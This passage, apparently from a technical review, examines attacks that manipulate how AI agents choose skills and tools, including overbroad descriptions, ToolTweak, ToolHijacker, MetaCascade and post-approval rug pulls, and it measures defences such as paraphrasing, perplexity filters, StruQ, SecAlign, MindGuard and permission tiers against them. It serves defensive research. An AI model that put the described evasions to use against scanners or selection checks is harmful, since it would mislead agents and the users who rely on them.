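where eᵢ is the embedding of phrase i. It is there to catch triggers that are too narrow. A description that listed recipes, mortgages and travel would get a high value, whether or not the skill could handle all three. The system's two measures of overbreadth depend on the distance between trigger phrases and exclusion phrases, so as defined they have no value for a description without exclusions.

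Using several scanners doesn't solve the problem either. On ClawHub, Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of skills flagged by any of three scanners were flagged by only one. Two of the scanners, VirusTotal and a static code analyser, mainly look for malware and dangerous code, so they can't usefully confirm a warning from SkillSpector about a trigger. ClawHub's final verdict comes from a language model that receives SkillSpector's results, and the researchers caution that agreement between the two may reflect shared methods rather than independent confirmation.

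### Outside the directory and after approval

These rules and checks apply only to those who adopt them. A user can connect an MCP server to Claude without going through Anthropic's directory, and an open registry can publish a broad description with or without a warning. *Skilldex* follows the general principle that warnings never block an installation. OpenClaw runs its checks before publishing a skill, but SkillSpector's warnings alone don't block publication. NVIDIA is stricter with its own catalogue. It scans skills for trigger abuse before publication and says the results help it block or fix risky ones. When NVIDIA described this process, it planned to measure trigger accuracy but had not yet added that metric.

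Approval also covers only the description that the reviewer saw, so the "rug pulls" that Invariant Labs warned of can get around it. The problem is older than language-model agents. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant that found developers could change a skill's backend after approval. Anthropic says it reviews listed software on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI may remove plugins that later break its rules, but users may see the new description before either company does.

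For skills, Jiang and colleagues recommend version pinning, which keeps a user on one version until they choose to update. NVIDIA signs the files in its verified skills so that users can detect changes made after publication. Both measures help keep a reviewed description in place, but they don't show that it was narrow to begin with, and a publisher can sign a new version that claims more. Rewording a description can also weaken an automated review, although NVIDIA says it has built in protections against skills written to manipulate its scanner's analysis.

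## What can the agent itself do at the moment of choice?

A registry reviews a description before anyone has made a request. An agent choosing a capability also knows what the user wants and which files are open, so it can be stricter about what it activates. The defences researchers have tested at this stage weaken attacks on selection but don't stop them, mostly because these defences still depend on text the attacker wrote. Agents would probably benefit more from evidence that the description's author doesn't control, and from limits on what a wrongly chosen capability can do.

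### How sure should an agent be?

Suppose a capability fits the present request with probability p. If it fits, activating it brings a benefit B compared with doing without it. If it doesn't fit, activating it does harm H. On average, activation pays when

p·B > (1 − p)·H.

Adding p·H to both sides and dividing by B + H gives a threshold for p:

p > H / (B + H).

The threshold is 0.5 if H equals B, and 0.95 if H is 19 times B. An agent can therefore accept more doubt about a skill that reformats a table, because the user can easily undo the change, but it should be nearly certain before it activates one that deploys code to production.

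Even a harmless skill has some H. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its coding agent, an active skill's instructions stay in the conversation for the rest of the session. When the conversation grows too long, Claude Code summarises it and re-attaches the first 5,000 tokens of each skill it has used, starting with the most recent, up to 25,000 tokens in total. Five long skills fill that allowance, so a skill activated by mistake can push out one the user still needs.

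A strict threshold can also make an agent miss useful skills. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 will skip a skill that it is 90% sure about, although the skill would have helped nine times out of ten. Agents already tend to leave good skills unused, and a high threshold for every skill would make this worse. It makes more sense to set each capability's threshold according to the harm it could do.

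The agent can also ask the user. Suppose a question takes c of the user's time and attention, the user always knows the answer, and the agent activates the capability only if the answer is yes. Asking is worth p·B − c on average. This is better than doing nothing when p > c/B, and better than activating without asking when p < 1 − c/H. If B and H are both 1 and c is 0.1, the agent should ask whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If H is 19 instead, the upper limit rises to about 0.995. If B and H are both 1 but c is 0.6, asking is never the best choice.

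### Evidence that the author doesn't control

All of this assumes a sound estimate of p, and most agents estimate p by comparing the request with the description. When a user asks about mortgage payments, an accurate description of the invented recipe skill might lead an agent to put p at 0.02. If the skill's author rewrites the description to claim that the skill handles every calculation, the estimate might rise to 0.97, which passes even the strict threshold. A high threshold can then backfire, because a mortgage skill whose description accurately lists its limits might score 0.90, and an agent using the strict threshold would reject it and load the recipe skill.

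Bayes' rule shows what has gone wrong. The odds that a capability fits, after the agent reads that it covers the request, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(description covers the request | capability fits) / P(description covers the request | it doesn't fit).

Suppose a skill has a one in ten chance of fitting a request before the agent reads its description. An honest description might cover 90% of the requests that the skill fits and 1% of the others. A match is then 90 times as likely when the skill fits as when it doesn't, which raises the odds of a fit from 1:9 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%. A description that covers everything matches whether or not the skill fits, so the probability should stay at one in ten. An agent that can't tell an honest description from one written to match everything will give both the same credit.

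The agent therefore needs some evidence that the author can't simply write. There are several possible sources, each with weaknesses:

- **File types.** A program can check that the user is working on a PDF before it offers a PDF skill. But a skill can suit the file and not the request, and an outsider can plant a file that passes the check.
- **Verified behaviour.** Someone other than the author can run the capability on requests from every subject it claims to cover, much as Tang and colleagues tested their data tools. Such tests take work, and they go out of date when the author changes the code.
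- **Past use.** The agent can record how often the user kept or undid a capability's results. This record has to be separate for each kind of request, because a good history with recipes is no evidence about mortgages. It is also empty for anything new. Public download counts are a poor substitute because sellers can inflate them.
- **The user's explicit request.** When a user asks for a skill by name, the agent hardly needs the description. Lookalike names remain a risk.

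### Paraphrasing and perplexity filters

The agent can also keep relying on descriptions but remove whatever gives a tool an unfair advantage. Sneh and colleagues tested this against ToolTweak, their attack that refines a tool's name and description over repeated trials. Before choosing, the agent's own model rewrote every tool's description in neutral language. The table shows the percentage of the time the agent then picked the target tool. With five tools and no attack, it was about 20%.

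| Model | Refined text, no defence | Refined text, paraphrased | Attacker adapts to paraphrasing | Fixed suffix, no defence | Fixed suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82 | 49 | 60 | 69 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74 | 63 | 68 | 76 | 38 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51 | 33 | 45 | 89 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49 | 30 | 38 | 56 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 34 | 47 | 61 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 27 | 34 | 38 | 20 |

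Paraphrasing works well against the fixed suffix because a neutral rewrite can drop its generic praise and urging without losing any information about the tool. On Grok, this removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. Paraphrasing works less well against the refined text because the bias is in statements that look factual, which a faithful paraphrase has to keep. On GPT-OSS, it removed only about a fifth of the refined text's advantage. Paraphrasing also leaves tool names unchanged, including flattering ones. When the attacker refined the text against an agent that paraphrased, the rates rose again on all six models, and the defence no longer helped on Llama and Qwen.

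A false claim of scope is likely to survive paraphrasing for the same reason. "Handles any calculation" is already neutral in tone, and a model asked to paraphrase it accurately would have no reason to narrow it unless it had other information about the skill. Sneh and colleagues didn't test this, since all of their tools suited the requests. They judged the defence by how evenly the agent spread its choices over the five tools, which is reasonable when the tools are equivalent, but an agent should never choose a tool that doesn't fit the request.

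They also examined a perplexity filter, which would reject high-scoring descriptions because manipulated text was expected to be less predictable than ordinary prose. But when they used GPT-2 to score descriptions from the DeepSeek and Llama attacks, the attackers' text had lower perplexity on average than the originals, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely. A filter that rejected low scores instead would also reject honest descriptions written in ordinary prose.

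The attackers' descriptions were typically much longer than the others, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. Sneh and colleagues suggest a simple classifier based on both measures, but they didn't build one. Such a classifier might well flag careful developers' descriptions too, because Anthropic and others advise developers to write detailed ones.

### Training a model to ignore commands

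Shi and colleagues tried a different set of defences against ToolHijacker, whose description has one part written for the search and another for the final choice. The selection instructions in their experiments already included a simple defence known as sandwiching, which repeats the task after the list of tools so that the last thing the model reads is a trusted instruction. They then replaced the agent's model with versions trained to resist injected commands:

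- StruQ puts trusted instructions and outside data in separate channels. Its developers train the model to follow instructions only from the trusted channel.
- SecAlign trains the model on inputs that contain injected commands, each paired with a safe and an unsafe response, so that it learns to prefer the safe one.

The researchers tested each defense on seven tasks from MetaTool and seven from ToolBench, with 100 phrasings per task. Against the gradient-free version of the attack, the StruQ model still chose the malicious tool for 99.7% of requests on MetaTool and 92.7% on ToolBench. It chose a correct tool for only one of the 700 MetaTool requests. SecAlign did slightly better, at 96.7% and 90.4%. Against the gradient version, SecAlign lowered the rates to 88.7% and 87.4%.

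Shi and colleagues attribute the defence's failure to the wording, which stays close to the task and contains no obvious commands. A more basic limit is that a model must use the descriptions as evidence to choose a tool, so a false statement in the data channel can mislead it even if it obeys no instructions there. The results also hint that ToolHijacker works largely through claims, although its text can include firm directions. But the two models may instead have failed to recognise commands in a form that was absent from their training.

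Detectors did no better. Known-answer detection places a test before the suspect text, such as an instruction to repeat a phrase and ignore what follows. If the model doesn't repeat the phrase, the text has presumably diverted it from the instruction. This can catch text that hijacks the model, but it misses a tool description that stays on its subject, because the model still repeats the phrase.

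The perplexity detectors flagged any text that scored above a limit set from 100 clean descriptions. One scored the whole description, and the other scored windows of five or ten tokens to catch a strange phrase in otherwise normal text. Each detector was tested on 28 malicious descriptions, seven for each combination of dataset and attack version.

| Detector | Malicious descriptions caught (of 28) | Benign tools flagged, MetaTool | Benign tools flagged, ToolBench |
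|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer | 0 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Perplexity, whole text | 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Perplexity, short windows | 6 | 0% | 3.0% |

The windowed detector caught six manipulated tool descriptions, five of them from the gradient version of the attack, which can leave awkward phrases. On ToolBench, the detector would also have flagged nearly 290 of the 9,650 benign tools.

### Reranking and scanning against MetaCascade

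Some defences read the whole skill rather than its description alone. Wen and colleagues tested four of them against MetaCascade, the attack that copies a real skill and gives the copy a more competitive name and description. Two rerank the search results:

- SkillRouter's reranker, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, scores each candidate again from the task and the skill's full text.
- SkillResolve groups candidates that offer the same capability and estimates how useful each would be for the request. Its purpose is to keep risky near-duplicates away from the agent.

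The other two inspect skills for security problems:

- SkillSieve starts with a fast local check, then has a language model analyse the skill in a structured way, and finally puts it to a jury of three models. The verdict is safe, malicious or contested.
- SkillScan combines a search for fixed patterns with classification by a language model. It looks for injected prompts, data theft, attempts to gain extra privileges and supply-chain risks.

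The table gives success rates averaged over two agents and four skill collections. For comparison, it includes SkillJect, an attack that hides a harmful operation in a script and rewrites SKILL.md to present the script as a necessary setup step.

| Defence | MetaCascade, average | MetaCascade, range | SkillJect, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 67–78% | 28% |
| SkillRouter | 67% | 55–75% | 9% |
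| SkillResolve | 64% | 56–73% | 7% |
| SkillSieve | 67% | 59–74% | 4% |
| SkillScan | 55% | 38–69% | 4% |

Averaged over the four defences, MetaCascade still succeeded in 63.33% of tasks. The rerankers have little evidence for rejecting the malicious skill, because it is a copy that can do the job, and reading the full text only confirms that it is relevant. The scanners also have little to detect, since Wen and colleagues changed the name and description but added no harmful code. Both scanners cut the success of SkillJect, which does contain harmful content, by more than 85%.

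A real attacker would presumably want the copied skill to do damage, which would give the scanners more to find, so the 55% and 67% may be too pessimistic for a complete attack. But the attacker could also publish a clean copy and add the harmful part later. Wen and colleagues tested each defence separately, so their results don't show how well a reranker and a scanner would work together. They also measured only the attacks' success, not how many legitimate skills the defences would remove.

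SkillRouter's approach should help more against overbreadth than it did here. If the recipe skill's description covers all calculations but its instructions cover only cups and grams, a model that reads both can notice the mismatch. MetaCascade contains no such mismatch. An attacker could pad the instructions with material on other calculations, such as mortgages, but that takes more effort than writing a false sentence in the description.

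### Tracing a call back to its cause

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MINDGUARD*, look inside the model instead. Their system uses attention, the set of weights that a language model computes to decide how much each earlier token contributes to the one it is writing. If a description strongly influenced a tool call, the tokens of the call should show strong attention to that description. MindGuard works as follows:

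- It divides the model's input into the user's request, each tool's metadata and any earlier results. It divides the call into the part that names the tool and the inputs.
- It combines the attention weights from the model's layers, giving most weight to the middle ones. It then removes "attention sinks", which are tokens that attract attention from everywhere even though they carry little meaning.
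- For each source and each part of the call, it squares the attention weights between their tokens and adds them up. Squaring plays down background noise. Ten weights of 0.01 add up to the same total as one weight of 0.1, but their squares add up to only a tenth as much.
- It compares the influence of every tool that the model didn't call with the influences that ought to explain the call.

The last step uses the ratio

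α = w(uncalled tool) / (w(user's request) + w(called tool)),

where w is the summed influence on the call. If α exceeds a threshold τ, MindGuard flags the call and names the uncalled tool as the culprit. In the Invariant Labs example, the addition tool's description redirected an email, so it should show an unusually strong influence on a call to the email tool.

Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on five open models, two of them both with and without reasoning, using a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. Its detection accuracy averaged about 95%, and when it correctly detected an attack, it identified the right tool 98.6% of the time on average. The table shows the trade-off on Qwen3-8B without reasoning, which had made 68 poisoned calls.

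| Threshold τ | Poisoned calls caught | False alarms when an ineffective poisoned description is present | False alarms with no poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The check adds less than a second and needs no further model calls, but it needs access to the model's internals, so only the model's provider or someone who runs an open model can use it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention isn't strictly causal. They argue informally that an attacker would find it hard to influence a call without attracting the model's attention, but they don't guarantee perfect detection.

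MindGuard has a more serious limitation against applicability poisoning, because it looks for influence from tools the model didn't call, while an overbroad description gets its own tool called. The called tool's weight is in the denominator of α, so a more persuasive description lowers α and makes the call look more normal. For example, if the user's request has a weight of 0.3, the called tool 0.5 and another tool 0.08, α is 0.08 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.10. If an inflated description doubles the called tool's weight to 1.0, α falls to about 0.06.

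Wang and colleagues exclude direct calls to a poisoned tool because, they argue, ordinary permission systems can handle them. That is plausible for a tool that tries to steal files, but not for a recipe skill that answers a mortgage question. Flagging calls strongly influenced by the chosen tool's description would not be enough either, because legitimate calls are also strongly influenced by it.

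### Reserving skills for explicit requests

Current agents have settings that take some choices away from the model. In Claude Code, a skill with the setting disable-model-invocation runs only when the user types its name. Until then, the skill's description stays out of the model's context, so the model can't activate the skill by mistake or be influenced by commands hidden in the description. Anthropic recommends this setting for actions that have side effects or depend on timing, such as deploying an application or sending a Slack message.

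Codex makes a similar distinction. OpenAI says users can invoke a skill explicitly by typing a dollar sign to mention it, or by opening the list of skills with a command. The drawback in both agents is that users have to know a skill exists and remember it at the right time. Requiring explicit invocation is reasonable for a handful of risky skills but would defeat the purpose of a library with thousands.

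Claude Code has a less drastic setting, called paths, that limits automatic activation to work on certain files. If a skill for CSV tables requires a file whose name ends in ".csv", Claude won't load it automatically during other work. A program can check this condition, which is rare for conditions on when a skill applies. The setting would keep the skill from loading automatically for most mortgage questions, but also when a user pastes a table into the conversation without opening a file.

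Both settings are in the SKILL.md file, so the skill's author decides whether to include them. A hostile author can leave them out or list a file pattern that matches everything. Users can add them to skills they have installed, but an update that replaces the file could remove them. Claude Code also has a when_to_use field for trigger phrases and example requests. It appends this text to the description, so the field gives the author more room to make claims and isn't an independent check.

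### When two capabilities match

Claude Code has a fixed rule for skills with the same name. A skill installed by the user's organisation overrides a personal skill, which overrides a project skill. A skill in a downloaded project therefore can't replace a personal skill by copying its name. Plugin skills have the plugin's name as a prefix, so they can't collide with the others.

The rule doesn't help when two skills have different names but overlapping descriptions, which is how displacement usually happens. In such cases, the agent could prefer the more specific match, as older planning systems do with rules. It would then choose a PDF form filler over a skill described as handling all documents. But an attacker can also write a specific description, as in ToolHijacker, so this preference would help against overly broad descriptions while making precisely targeted attacks easier.

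A rule based on the source is harder to manipulate. If two skills match about equally well, the agent could prefer the one from a publisher that the user or organisation already trusts. It would then often choose the originals over MetaCascade's copies, provided the originals came from trusted publishers. Wen and colleagues likewise conclude that skills' metadata and provenance need better protection. The drawback is that the agent would rarely choose good new skills from unknown authors, and it could choose a trusted publisher's broad skill over a specialist's better one.

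Sometimes none of the available capabilities fits, and the agent should choose nothing. Its instructions have to allow this, which the instructions in Shi and colleagues' experiments did not. An agent can also load a skill, find that its instructions don't fit the task, and look for something else, although in Claude Code the loaded instructions will stay in the conversation.

Asking the user can also fail. An agent that asks only when it is unsure won't ask about the recipe skill, because the false description has made it confident. It is safer to ask when the description is the only evidence that a skill fits the task and the possible harm is high. The agent should also tell the user what the skill does, based on its instructions or code. If the agent repeats the description, the user will be judging the same false claim.

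### Limiting the damage

Choosing better reduces the number of wrong activations, and restricting permissions reduces the harm each one can do. Restrictions also lower the certainty the agent needs before it uses a skill. If they cut H from 19 times B to the same size as B, the agent needs to be only 50% sure instead of 95%, so it can use helpful skills more often.

A system can grant permissions in four trust tiers:

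- At the first tier, the agent sees only a skill's metadata.
- At the second, it can read the instructions but can't act on them.
- At the third, the skill can act, but the user approves each action or a sandbox (a restricted environment) contains the effects.
- At the fourth, it acts without individual approvals, within preset limits and under monitoring.

An unknown skill would start at the first tier and rise only after someone has checked where it came from. A single safety violation would move it back down. The software has to enforce the boundaries between tiers. Otherwise the second tier is no safer than the third, because a model that can use tools may follow the instructions it reads. The tiers don't judge whether a skill suits the request, so a skill that reached the fourth tier by handling recipes could still activate for a request about mortgages.

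*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) applies two older security principles to this problem. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its job requires. Complete mediation means checking every action when it happens instead of relying on broad permission given at the start. For example, even if an agent holds a valid password for a user's email account, the system should still check whether the user's request covers sending this particular message to this person. The review lists such checks at the moment of action as one of the main unsolved problems.

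The application that runs the model is a natural place for checks. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the last programmable control point before a tool runs, since it has access to both the intended call and the state of the system. The paper finds that existing MCP defences concentrate on the tools themselves and leave gaps in this layer. Persuasive metadata also can't override a fixed rule enforced there.

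According to Anthropic, Claude Code's allowed-tools field pre-approves the listed tools while a skill is active. All other tools remain available, even though the field's name sounds like a restriction. A skill can therefore give itself broad access, and activating the wrong one can remove confirmation prompts the user would otherwise see. For skills stored in a project, the pre-approval takes effect only after the user trusts the project folder. To block a tool, the user has to add a separate deny rule.

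A skill in Claude Code can also contain shell commands that run before the model receives the skill's instructions. These commands are useful for inserting current data, such as recent changes to a file. But the commands in a wrongly activated skill may run before Claude can notice that the skill is irrelevant. A setting disables these commands for skills from users, projects and plugins, and organisations can enforce it.

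Codex places more of its limits outside the skill. By default it runs without network access, and on the user's own computer a sandbox typically confines it to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation. An approval policy determines when it must ask before acting. A wrongly chosen skill could still damage files in the workspace, but sending them elsewhere would be harder. The same limits also interrupt legitimate skills that need to download something.

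Asking the user to confirm works best for the few actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting data. If three of a task's 40 actions are hard to reverse, confirming every action means 40 interruptions instead of three, and users who see that many prompts may stop reading them. The prompt also has to show the full input, unlike the dialog in the Invariant Labs experiment. No prompt will appear when the recipe skill gives a user the wrong mortgage payment, because the agent doesn't need permission to write an answer.
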